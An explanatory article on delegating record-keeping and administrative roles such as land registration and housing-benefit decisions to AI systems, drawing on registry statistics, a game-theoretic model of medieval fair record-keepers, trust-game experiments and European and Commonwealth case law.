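# Delegating administrative and record-keeping roles in institutions to AI systems

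## What record-keeping roles are and what it means to give one to an AI system

Delegating a record-keeping role to an AI system means letting software make, change, certify or give out entries in a record that other people treat as settled. One such record is the land register of England and Wales. When somebody buys a house, the lawyer handling the purchase sends the signed transfer to HM Land Registry, the government department that keeps the register. A caseworker there compares the transfer with the existing entry, asks for anything missing, and replaces the seller's name with the buyer's.

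Many people then rely on the name in the register. A bank lends money against the house because the register lists the borrower as the owner, and some years later a buyer pays that person the full price for the same reason. According to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the register holds more than 27 million titles to land and property worth nearly £9 trillion, and people made about 201,000 requests a day to view it and its plans, maps and documents.

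Few people who consult the land register look at the signed transfer, and they have little reason to, because the entry itself makes the buyer the legal owner. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) explain that this holds even if the registry enters a buyer because of a forged transfer, as long as the application meets the other requirements for registration. The registry can correct the register afterwards, and the state compensates people who lose by the mistake. In 2025-26 HM Land Registry paid £2.4 million on 775 claims of all kinds. The largest payment, £580,183, concerned a forged transfer.

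Sometimes the true owner is best placed to notice that something is wrong. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) describes an application to transfer a bungalow worth £360,000. The owners received an alert about it, went to the house, and found new locks and a For Sale sign. The registry then cancelled the application. Staff identified 86 of the 4.4 million applications in 2024-25 as fraudulent, but that count excludes any forgery nobody noticed.

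### The roles and what they have in common

An *institution* is a lasting body or practice with roles and rules that people expect each other to follow, such as a court, a bank or a church. An *authoritative record* is one that law or custom treats as settling a question, such as who owns a house (the land register) or who won a case (the judgment). The *record-keeper* is the person, office or computer system that makes, changes, certifies and gives out the entries. A *ledger* is a common kind of record that lists transactions in order, so that people can work out balances from it. For example, a bank knows what it owes a customer only by adding up the payments in and subtracting the payments out.

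*Delegation* here means letting another party perform a task or use a power while the institution remains answerable for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. That makes sense between two firms, since a firm can pay damages or lose its licence, but much less sense for software, which can do neither. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI systems verifiable identities, keeps a human owner responsible for the system and uses delegation only to give the system a limited permission, such as leave to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Like that owner, a land registry that let software enter transfers could restrict which transfers it entered and for how long, but would still owe compensation when an entry was wrong.

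The land registrar is one of several officials and professionals who do this kind of work.

| Role | Example of an entry | Who acts on it | What that person does not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeper | Posts a supplier's invoice to a company's ledger | A bank that reads the yearly accounts before it lends | The invoice and the delivery note |
| Registrar | Replaces the seller's name with the buyer's in the land register | A mortgage lender | The signed transfer |
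| Court clerk | Enters a judgment for an unpaid debt | The bailiff who collects it | The hearing and the disputed contract |
| Benefits officer | Records a household's income and the award that follows | The office that pays the money out | The payslips and the tenancy agreement |
| Notary | Certifies that a named person signed a power of attorney | A foreign bank that opens an account to the holder | The passport and the signing |
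| Keeper or interpreter of a religious code | Records, for a rabbinical court, that a couple has divorced under Jewish law | A rabbi in another city whom one of them asks to conduct a new marriage | The handing over of the bill of divorce |

In every row, somebody acts on an entry without seeing the evidence behind it. This lets strangers deal with each other, but it also means a wrong entry can spread widely before anyone questions it.

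Record-keeping roles differ in how much judgement an entry requires. A bookkeeper who copies an amount from an invoice is mostly transcribing. A benefits officer may have to decide whether a lodger's rent counts as income, and a religious judge may have to interpret a text, so their entries record decisions. An institution that automates data entry can unintentionally delegate some of these decisions too.

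### How an AI agent differs from older software

Computers kept records for decades without AI, using software that follows rules programmers wrote in advance. For a land transfer, such software might change the register entry if the seller's name on the transfer matches the name in the register, the fee has arrived and no restriction stands against the title. Otherwise, it would pass the application to a caseworker. By 2021, registries in countries such as New Zealand and Australia had partly or wholly automated changes of ownership and returned most applications within seconds, according to HM Land Registry's *Automation in land registration* (2021). HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) says that the registry for England and Wales has fully automated several simpler kinds of application, including the removal of a dead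 owner's name. It does not describe this automation as AI.

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, it only produces text. It does this piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change files, databases and other systems over many steps. The model produces a command, such as a request for the entry on a given title. An ordinary program carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model then produces the next command, until the task is finished. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a model that can update an incident record or restart a service has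 become part of how an organisation controls its systems, and that people easily overlook this change because a chat window looks like conversation.

In practice, AI agents differ from older software in having discretion. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes traditional automation as working within a fixed set of actions and a predefined sequence, whereas agents work from vague and incomplete instructions in ordinary language. Suppose the register names Katherine Jones as owner, but the transfer is signed by Katie Evans and comes with a covering letter and a scanned marriage certificate. The fixed rules above would send the application to a caseworker because the names differ. An agent can use the letter and the certificate to match both names to one woman and make the change, even though no programmer foresaw the case. It can also get the case wrong, for instance by accepting a certificate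 that belongs to a different Katherine Jones, and its note on the file will read as smoothly as a correct one. A wrong entry that raises no warning and looks correct is a *silent error*.

Fixed rules also produce silent errors. If a programmer forgets a condition, the system makes the same wrong entry in every case where that condition matters. But because the error is consistent, staff who find the faulty rule can usually list the titles it affected. An agent's mistakes may depend on the wording of a letter or on chance, so finding one gives staff much less guidance on where to look for the rest.

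### Three degrees of handover

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI system drafts each new entry, and a caseworker compares the draft with the papers before entering it herself. How well this protects the record depends on how carefully she compares them. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which is known as automation bias, and someone who has seen five hundred correct drafts in a row will probably read the next one quickly.

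HM Land Registry uses AI mostly for supporting work of this sort. Its staff use an AI assistant to find answers in the registry's practice guidance. Another AI tool extracts data from scanned records of local land charges, which are planning conditions, tree preservation orders and similar burdens on a property, and the results have to pass quality checks. For the London Borough of Newham, this took four people four weeks. The registry estimated that it would have taken twenty people three months without AI, or roughly 260 person-weeks instead of 16. The saving is large even if that estimate was too high.

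An institution can go further and let the AI system make the entries while a person checks a sample of them. Sampling is easy to overrate, because it corrects very few errors unless the ones it finds share a cause that staff can search for. The registry received about 4.6 million applications to change the register in 2025-26. Suppose an AI system handled all of them and got one in a thousand wrong, and caseworkers re-examined a random 2 per cent and caught every mistake in that sample. They would review 92,000 entries and find about 92 of the 4,600 wrong ones. They could estimate the error rate reasonably well, but some 4,500 wrong entries would remain in the register for banks and buyers to act on.

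At the highest level of delegation, the AI system makes entries and decisions on its own, and a person looks at a case only if somebody complains. Rule-based software already handles the simpler land applications without a caseworker, but people decided beforehand which kinds of application were simple enough. With an AI agent, an institution may end up delegating that sorting too, which is where much of a caseworker's skill lies.

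The registry intends to automate more of its work. In its business plan for 2026-27, HM Land Registry (2026) commits to automating residential mortgage applications and keeping complex applications for caseworkers. Legal Futures' *Land Registry “will automate all simple requests” by 2035* reports a longer-term aim of automating almost all simple changes to the register. One of the business plan's headline indicators is the share of applications that the registry completes automatically, but the indicator for the quality of completed applications covers only those that caseworkers complete by hand. The registry also has internal indicators, which may well track automated errors. Still, an outsider who sees only the headline figures could watch automation grow without learning how accurate it is.

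A single register can use all three arrangements for different kinds of entry, and the law may rule out the third for some acts.

### How far organisations have gone

The most recent broad figures come from McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the firm's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents, a stage beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27 per cent the year before. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent. Of all respondents, 47 per cent reported scaling chatbots across the organisation, compared with about two in ten for agents.

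The shares are lower within any one line of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the same survey, reports 12 per cent for information technology, 11 per cent for knowledge management, 10 per cent for software engineering and 3 per cent for manufacturing.

These numbers are weak evidence about record-keeping. They come from employees and managers describing their own organisations, not from a count of systems. The survey's list of business functions has no heading for registers or official records, and bookkeeping presumably falls under "strategy and corporate finance". The breakdown of agent use by industry leaves out the public sector, where most registrars, court clerks and benefits officers work. A firm whose agents draft replies to customers and a firm whose agents post to the ledger can both answer that they are scaling agents, so the answer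 doesn't show which of the three degrees of handover applies or how often the agents are wrong.

The survey gives reason to be cautious about forecasts of workforce reductions. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in 2026, 14 per cent said it had, but the share expecting a reduction in the coming year had risen to 39 per cent.

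### What to settle before a handover

Anyone approving or judging the handover of a record-keeping role to an AI system needs to know what the record has to guarantee, whether the system can deliver it, and what the institution loses if people no longer do the work.

Different records carry different guarantees. The land register guarantees title and backs that guarantee with money. A company's ledger has to contain every transaction exactly once. A benefit file has to let the claimant or a tribunal trace why an award was reduced. Nigel Carruthers-Taylor, who spent forty years in records management, argues in IDM's *Why AI won't save your records program* that holding public bodies to account depends on records that are authentic, reliable, complete and accessible. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If an agent entered every transfer correctly but kept no trace of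 the papers it had processed, the register would be accurate but nobody could audit it.

Whether an AI system can do the work well has to be measured, and the natural comparison is with how well people do it now. An institution that does not know its own caseworkers' error rate cannot tell whether an AI system would do better or worse, and that rate is often less certain than one would expect. In 2025-26 HM Land Registry paid 80 claims for errors in register entries or omissions from them, at about £910,000 including costs. These claims are few compared with the 4.6 million applications it receives a year, but they do not show how often caseworkers make mistakes, because a claim may arrive years after the mistake and many mistakes probably never lead to one.

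The loss from people leaving the role is the hardest of the three to estimate, because some of what they contribute never appears in the entries. A caseworker who carelessly approves a forged transfer can lose her job, and she knows this while reviewing the papers. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that this kind of knowledge steadies delegation to people before anything goes wrong, whereas when an AI system makes a mistake, others respond to it and remain accountable. This argument about incentives leaves open whether thorough testing and narrow permissions could steady delegation to AI systems just as well. Institutions may also lose a way to build expertise. HM Land Registry expects its caseworkers to concentrate on complex applications as automation takes over the routine ones, so it may need a new way to train people who have never handled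 a routine one.

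## How a trusted record lets strangers deal with each other

Someone who buys a house from a stranger relies on the land register because she has no reason to trust the stranger. Merchants at medieval trade fairs had a similar problem. They bought on credit, or on the strength of a sample, from people who might never come back. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a mathematical model of how a record keeper could make such merchants honest even if nobody could force them to pay. The fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, partly inspired the model. Whether or not it describes those fairs accurately, the model can be used to work out what a record has to get right and how much goes wrong when it doesn't.

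### Why strangers cheat without a record

In the model, two merchants, A and B, make a deal, and each either keeps to it or cheats, for example by delivering cloth worse than the sample. The table gives each merchant's profit, with A's first.

| | B is honest | B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is honest | 1, 1 | −β, α |
| A cheats | α, −β | 0, 0 |

The temptation α is greater than 1, so a merchant gains more by cheating an honest partner than from an honest deal, but the partner loses more than the cheat gains by the switch. Suppose that merchants A and B each earn 100 coins from an honest deal, and that if only one cheats, the cheat earns 300 and the other loses 150. A does better by cheating whatever B does, earning 300 instead of 100 if B is honest and breaking even instead of losing 150 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so if they meet only once, both cheat and neither earns anything.

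Future deals can change this. Economists describe how much the future counts with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a coin from the next deal is worth 0.9 of a coin today, and a coin from the deal after that is worth 0.81. The more often deals happen, the higher δ is. Milgrom and colleagues show that future deals can keep merchants honest even if they never meet the same partner again, as long as everyone knows who cheated last time and refuses that person an honest deal. With the numbers above, this works if δ is at least 0.8.

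Few merchants at a large fair know that much about each other. The model assumes the extreme case, in which no two merchants meet twice and each knows only about his own past deals. Nobody can then build a reputation, so every merchant cheats every time.

### How an honest keeper changes the outcome

The model then adds a keeper of records, and each deal goes through six steps.

1. Before the deal, each merchant can pay the keeper a fee, Q, and ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
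2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated can appeal to the keeper. The appeal costs him C, and he can make it only if he paid the fee in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the keeper awards him damages, J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J, for instance because he has to sell land in a hurry.
6. If he refuses, the keeper enters the unpaid judgment in the record for good, and reports it to every later partner who asks.

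When a merchant has an unpaid judgment against him, the only punishment is that other merchants stop dealing honestly with him, which in practice means they refuse to trade with him. The record keeper cannot seize goods or lock anyone up.

Checking a stranger's record helps punish past cheats, which protects everyone, but each merchant would rather leave the expense to others. Step 3 gives him a selfish reason to pay the fee, because only merchants who paid it can appeal.

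Milgrom and colleagues prove that honest trade is an equilibrium, meaning that no merchant gains by being the one to depart from it, exactly when

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left side is the value of a merchant's good name, which is a profit of 1 from every later deal, less the fee, discounted to today. The middle is his cost of paying damages. On the right, α − 1 is the extra profit from cheating, and f(C) is included because a victim won't appeal to recover less than the appeal costs. Damages must therefore be high enough to cancel the gain from cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but low enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose his good name.

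Suppose the fee is 20 coins, an appeal costs 50, and paying damages costs the payer no more than the damages. With δ at 0.9, each later deal earns 80 after the fee, and together the later deals are worth 80 × 0.9/0.1 = 720 today. Cheating earns 200 more than honest dealing, so damages between 200 and 720 are high enough to deter cheating and low enough that a cheat would still pay them. If the keeper sets them at 300, a cheat ends up 100 worse off than if he had been honest, and he still pays because refusing would lose him the 720 from later deals.

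Suppose merchants trade less often, so δ is 0.7. A good name is then worth only 80 × 0.7/0.3, or about 187, and no level of damages deters cheating. If the keeper awards 200, the cheat leaves without paying. If the keeper awards 150, he pays and is still 50 better off than an honest merchant.

The condition can hold even in harsh circumstances. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest dealing, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages a merchant pays is lost along the way. Honest trade still barely survives when δ is 0.9.

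When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody appeals, the keeper never awards damages, and merchants pay only the fee. An institution that had received no complaints for years might decide it didn't need a complaints procedure, even though the procedure was the reason nobody had cause to complain.

### Cheaper records and missing entries

Software could make a record much cheaper to consult. In the model's example where honest trade fails, cutting the fee from 20 to 5 raises the value of a good name from about 187 to about 222. This is more than the 200 gained by cheating, so honest trade becomes possible.

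However, the model assumes that the keeper never makes a mistake. If the cheaper keeper sometimes fails to record an unpaid judgment, a cheat who refuses to pay does not always lose his good name. If the keeper misses 15 refusals in 100, the average cost of refusing falls to 85 per cent of 222, or about 188, which cancels the whole benefit of the lower fee.

Where merchants have more to lose, honest trade can survive a much less accurate record. In the example with a fee of 20 and δ at 0.9, the same calculation gives honest trade even if the keeper misses seven refusals in ten. The acceptable error rate therefore varies between registers, depending on what people gain by cheating and what they lose from a bad entry.

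These averages also hold only if nobody can predict which refusals the keeper will miss. If merchants learn that the keeper overlooks debts written in a certain form, they will use that form and cheat without risk, even if the overall error rate is tiny. For an AI system that reads documents, how predictable its mistakes are may therefore matter more than how often it makes them.

### What keeps the keeper honest

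A record keeper whom everyone believes can profit by abusing that trust. Milgrom and colleagues examine in detail a keeper who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless an honest merchant pays a bribe. In their solution, merchants expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand at every later deal. A good name is then worthless to a merchant who has paid, and the merchant's best option is to cheat once and leave.

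With a fee of 20 and δ at 0.9, that last act of cheating earns at most 280, before subtracting the bribe. Refusing the bribe loses the merchant today's deal but keeps future deals worth 720, so he refuses and doesn't consult the keeper that day. The keeper then gets neither the bribe nor the fee, and so has no reason to make the threat, even if the merchant can't warn anyone else.

Milgrom and colleagues do not solve the opposite case, in which a merchant with an unpaid judgment bribes the keeper to hide it, and they suspect that this kind of dishonesty is the hardest to prevent. An extorted merchant wants the abuse to stop, but a bribe benefits both the merchant and the keeper. It harms a later partner, who doesn't know that there was anything to hide.

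In that case, the keeper is held back by the business he would lose if the truth came out. Suppose, to simplify, that he earns 100 a period and has a discount factor of 0.9. His future income is then worth 100 × 0.9/0.1 = 900 today. If exposure is certain, only a bribe of more than 900 tempts him. If the chance of exposure is one in four, his expected loss is 225, so a bribe of 230 is enough. The merchant in the earlier example could afford that, since he can earn up to 280 by cheating once more. Doubling the chance of exposure protects the record as much as doubling the keeper's income, and is probably cheaper.

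An AI system has no such income and no business to lose. What it enters in the record depends on its training, its instructions and the documents it receives. This is partly an advantage, because nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But something must replace the 900 that kept the medieval keeper honest, and it can only come from the people and organisations around the system.

The employees who write the AI system's instructions and set its permissions are the closest match to the clerk who used to keep the record. They too have salaries and careers to lose, but they could collect far more in bribes. Suppose that exposure would cost an employee 900, and that each of 500 applicants would pay 50 for a false entry. A clerk working by hand would have to falsify 500 files to collect all 25,000, and a colleague might notice any one of them. An employee who can change the system's instructions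 might collect the same amount with one change. An institution that automates a register without increasing its scrutiny of these few employees therefore makes bribery more attractive.

The company that supplies the system has a strong incentive to avoid scandal, because it could lose all its customers if someone proved it had tampered with records. It has much less incentive to prevent ordinary errors. Unless the contract provides for checks and penalties, the company is paid the same for wrong entries that nobody notices as for correct ones.

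The institution itself may have a financial reason to prevent mistakes, as HM Land Registry does because it compensates people who lose by its errors. But many institutions pay nothing for a wrong entry and face little risk of losing users. In the model, merchants could refuse to consult a keeper who demanded a bribe, but a house buyer cannot switch to another land registry and a claimant cannot choose another benefits office. For a public monopoly, compensation, outside audit and the risk to named officials' careers have to provide the incentive that competition provides in the model. In a religious court, a judge's standing in the community may provide part of that incentive.

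The model also leaves out one way to get a false entry. A defaulter at the fair had to approach a keeper who knew he was selling a false entry and could have reported the offer. An applicant to an AI system may only need to find wording that the system accepts. This requires no bribe or dishonest employee, so nobody has a chance to refuse.

### Did the Champagne fairs work this way?

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, conclude from historical evidence that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and foreign merchants could bring cases at most levels. From the 1170s the counts also appointed fair-wardens, officials who policed and regulated the fairs. By the 1220s at the latest, the wardens held a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register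 contracts and unpaid creditors could complain. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

Merchants could also choose between public courts. The town of Provins had a mayor's court, which foreign merchants sometimes preferred to the count's. A local priory held court daily during the first week of the autumn fair and was known for quick judgments and modest fees. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave courts a reason to judge impartially. Fees were the only regular income of the town governments that ran the mayors' courts. The idea that a keeper stays honest to keep his customers therefore fits the evidence fairly well, although these keepers also had bailiffs and prisons to back them.

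The two accounts partly agree. Milgrom and colleagues call their model a stylisation. They acknowledge that merchants did not have to consult anyone before each contract, and they describe fairs that admitted only merchants in good standing and locked up those caught cheating. They argue that such force did not reach a merchant who had gone home. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that it often did, since by the 1270s the fair wardens claimed a mandate to enforce contracts made at the fairs everywhere. When an official in Artois imprisoned a merchant on his way to the fairs in the 1280s, the wardens threatened to exclude everyone from Artois. Exclusion was therefore a real threat, but it came from a public authority and was aimed at a whole population instead of one defaulter.

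This criticism doesn't affect the model as theory, because whether the inequality holds doesn't depend on what happened in Provins. The model shows that an accurate record could, under stated conditions, keep strangers honest without force, but not that any great market ever ran that way. The fairs therefore can't serve as a precedent for a record-keeper, human or automated, that has no court to back it. Milgrom and colleagues themselves expect state enforcement to prevail as trade grows, because merchants who can rely on a court to seize a defaulter's property no longer have to pay to check every partner.

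### What experiments on record-keeping found

People need records partly because they forget. *Reciprocity*, a review of research on how people return favours and injuries, cites laboratory experiments in which people trying to keep track of ten partners over several rounds made errors more than 20 per cent of the time.

*Recordkeeping alters economic history by promoting reciprocity* (Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues, 2009) used a trust game to test what happens when people can write things down. In the game, an investor receives 10 units of money and can send any part to a trustee. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, and an investor who expects this sends nothing, so both miss out on the gain from tripling.

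The most detailed account in Japanese of the experiment's design and results is Miwa's *取引の意思決定と会計記録* (三輪, 2012). Players met the same partners for ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In the simple version, each player had one partner, and in the complex version, five investors dealt with the same five trustees at once. Some players had a text box on their screens for notes, while others had none and could not bring pen and paper.

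Players took more notes when they had more to remember. With five partners, 78 per cent wrote something down, and 54 per cent did so from the first round. With one partner, the shares were 50 and 18 per cent. In the complex version, investors with notes varied their investments more between trustees, and the amounts they sent followed each trustee's past behaviour more closely. Trustees more often returned half of what they had received, which the researchers counted as fair. In the last five rounds, investors' returns also varied less than without notes. Miwa reports that these differences were statistically significant but does not give their size, so the review is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance.

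Basu and colleagues conclude that records reduce the risk of dealing with strangers. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, since the players met the same partners throughout and each could see only her own notes. The notes helped players remember, but nobody had to trust an entry made by someone else, whereas a mortgage lender has to do so when it reads the land register.

Miwa also ran a small pilot in which players had to record amounts received and paid in a fixed form, closer to real accounts. Investors with records again responded more strongly to how trustees had behaved, but trustees' responses to investors did not differ significantly. The pilot used unpaid students and had only one session without records, so its results are tentative. They suggest that records may affect investors' decisions about whom to trust more than trustees' decisions about whether to be trustworthy.

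A later experiment in Brazil suggests the opposite. Sixty-four accounting students at a public university in Bahia played a trust game in fixed pairs for twenty rounds, and half of the pairs had to keep notes from the eleventh round. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average amount that trustees returned rose by about 20 per cent in pairs without notes and fell by about 7 per cent in pairs with notes. After adjusting for the change in pairs without notes, note-keeping was associated with a drop of 2.3 units in the average amount returned per round, from about 9.6.

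The researchers attribute this to crowding out, in which people who feel watched stop being generous for its own sake and start to calculate. This is plausible for two people who already deal with each other directly, but the evidence is thin. The analysis included only 28 pairs after the researchers dropped four that broke the rules, all from the group with notes. That group also returned more than the other at the start, though not significantly more, so some of the later fall may be a drift back towards the average.

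The two experiments are compatible. In Bahia each player had only one partner to remember and could not switch to another, so notes added little information and may have felt like surveillance. With five partners, notes helped people work out whom to trust. Official registers are closer to the five-partner experiment, because people usually consult them to decide whether to deal with a stranger. There is less reason to expect detailed records to help a small group that already works on trust, such as a parish committee.

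### Evidence from early societies

Basu and Waymire (2006), in *Recordkeeping and Human Evolution*, argue that permanent records appear when exchange between strangers becomes too complex for memory, and then make even more complex exchange possible. In their account, records matter because a third party can check them afterwards to settle a dispute. A third party can't do this with private memory or with the private notes in the trust games.

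Anthropologists' descriptions of societies fit this view. *Memory, transaction records, and The Wealth of Nations* (Basu, Kirk and Waymire, 2009) finds that societies that record transactions tend to have more impersonal exchange and a finer division of labour. *Accounting Institutions Emerge Very Early in an Economy's Development* (Basu, Kirk and Waymire) reports further tests on a standard sample of societies and concludes that record-keeping starts very early and encourages markets and hierarchies to emerge. *The role of writing and recordkeeping in the cultural evolution* (Mullins, Whitehouse and Atkinson, 2013) adds that writing helps large groups enforce norms and share an identity, as well as track reputations.

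It is hard to tell cause from effect here, because a society with busy markets also has more to write down. Basu and Waymire themselves expect influence in both directions. The evidence shows that records and dealings between strangers usually go together, but not how much trade a society would lose if its records became less reliable. An institution would want to know that before handing record-keeping to AI systems.

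### What a record must guarantee

The model and its critics suggest six conditions a record must meet for strangers to rely on it. The table lists the failure each condition prevents at a merchants' fair and who is most likely to notice it.

| The record must be | What goes wrong otherwise | Who is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | A defaulter's entry is missing, and he goes on trading | The old victim, if he looks; new partners, once he cheats them |
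| Accurate | An honest merchant appears as a defaulter, and others turn him away | The honest merchant |
| Hard to alter | A defaulter gets his entry erased | Nobody, unless an older copy exists |
| Open to query | Merchants trade without knowing whom to avoid | Anyone who tries to ask |
| Open to challenge | Victims stop reporting, and false entries stay | Anyone with a complaint |
| Kept by someone with reason to be honest | The keeper demands bribes, or sells silence | The merchant who refuses to pay; nobody, if both sides gain |

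An institution that judges an AI record-keeper by the number of complaints will hear about false accusations much sooner than about omissions and erasures, because people have reason to object to false entries against them, while those who benefit from a missing entry keep quiet. To find omissions and erasures, the institution has to compare the record with something outside it, such as the original documents or an earlier copy. Some records have a partial check built in. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, enters every transaction in two places, so it can reveal that one of the two entries is missing.

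Completeness also depends on people who don't work for the record-keeper. The keeper at the fair learned of a default only because the victim thought an appeal was worth the trouble. If an AI system makes complaining slower or more confusing, for instance by sending every complaint to a chatbot that cannot change an entry, the record will become less complete even if the system correctly enters everything it receives.

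People must be able to correct a trusted record but not alter it, and these two conditions seem to conflict. Record-keepers usually resolve this by correcting a mistake with a new dated entry and leaving the old one visible. Readers can then see the current position and how it came about, including any attempt to hide a default.

The right to challenge an entry deserves more emphasis than it has in the model. There, a victim can complain about his partner, but a merchant whom the keeper has wrongly listed cannot clear his name. The model works without this right because its keeper judges every dispute perfectly. Real keepers make mistakes, so someone other than the keeper has to be able to hear the merchant's objection.

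## Deciding which parts of a role may be delegated

Most jobs include some tasks that an institution could safely delegate to an AI system and others that it couldn't. In half an hour, a benefits officer may copy figures from a payslip, decide what counts as income, and sign a letter ending a family's payments. An institution therefore needs to split the job into tasks, find out what the law allows for each one, and estimate how much harm mistakes could do.

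### One claim in eight parts

Suppose Anna Weber applies for *Wohngeld*, the German housing benefit for people on low incomes. The amount depends on her household's size, income and rent. Her adult son Jonas works in another city, rents a room there and comes home at weekends. He belongs to her household only if her flat is the centre of his life, and counting him changes the household's size and income.

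| Part of the work | Example from the Webers' claim | Judgement needed | Legal power used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capturing facts | Copying the rent from the lease | Little | None |
| Classifying facts | Treating money from Anna's sister as a gift or as regular income | Often a lot | None formally, though the award may depend on it |
| Entering facts | Saving the household's details in the benefit file | Little | None, unless saving them triggers a payment |
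| Reconciling | Comparing Anna's payslips with her bank statements and explaining any difference | Some | None |
| Certifying | Confirming to another office that Anna receives the benefit | Little | Yes |
| Interpreting a rule | Working out what "centre of life" means for someone who is home only at weekends | A lot | Yes, if the reading binds other staff |
| Deciding the case | Granting, reducing or refusing the benefit | Varies | Yes |
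| Changing the rule | Instructing staff to stop counting people like Jonas | A lot | Yes |

Certifying takes little judgement but uses legal power, because another office will act on the certificate without seeing the file. Classifying payments takes judgement but uses no legal power, so an AI system that does it better than any officer still has no authority to refuse a claim. A system with authority to issue certificates may not be accurate enough to do it.

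The parts of a role are harder to separate in practice than in a written description. If a form has a box for the number of people in the household, whoever fills it in has to decide whether to count someone who rents a room elsewhere and is home from Friday evening to Sunday. An AI system that enters a number has interpreted the law, and an officer who opens the file later sees only that number. It would be safer to have the system enter those facts and leave the box empty for the officer.

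A change to the rule can be just as easy to miss. Suppose somebody adds a line to the AI system's instructions telling it to count only people who sleep in the flat at least four nights a week. That person has changed the rule for every later claim, possibly without the head of the office knowing. An institution should therefore let only people with the authority to change its rules approve edits to the instructions.

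No set of instructions covers every case. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer science and law both recognise this problem of under-specification, and both have ways of keeping an agent to what the person instructing it wants. An officer told to clear a backlog knows not to do this by refusing all the difficult claims, but an institution can't assume that an AI system knows this without testing it.

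### Who holds the power to decide

A statute usually gives the power to decide to a particular minister, authority or official. In English law and the legal systems derived from it, the holder generally can't pass the power on unless the statute allows it. But ministers can't personally decide millions of claims, and in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) England's Court of Appeal accepted that officials may use a minister's powers in the minister's name. The court reasoned that the minister answers to Parliament for what the officials do, and so must give important work to competent people.

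That reasoning doesn't fit software very well, and some legislatures have settled the matter by statute. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only if another legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion or margin of assessment. For social benefits, including Anna's, a separate German provision allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss, which seem to include Jonas's weekends at home.

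Legislators wrote these provisions with rule-based software in mind. An AI agent is literally a computer, but it is less clear what it means for an officer to be responsible for a system when she can't predict how it will interpret a letter. A cautious institution would get legal advice on this before letting an agent decide anything.

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can go wrong if the law doesn't clearly cover automated decisions. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third objected that an authority shouldn't be able to disown something that looked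 to everyone like its decision. Courts elsewhere need not follow the majority, but they could similarly find that an AI-written award letter has no legal effect, leaving the person who relied on it to bear the loss.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The German provision on social benefits is one such national law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

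In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for institutions to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The case involved a bank that had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same year, Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber pointed to staff who reviewed the automated findings, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was more than symbolic.

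If Anna's officer almost always accepts the household size that the AI system suggests, the suggestion may therefore count as the decision. The SCHUFA case concerned a private lender, so applying it to a benefits office takes a further, fairly small step. To show that officers really decide, the office could record how long they spend on each file, what else they consult and how often they overrule the system. Officers might rarely overrule the system because it is good or because they aren't reading carefully, so the office would also need to insert known errors and count how many the officers catch.

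People can also demand an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in her position are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A language model's own explanation may not meet this standard, because the reason it gives afterwards can be plausible without being what produced the result.

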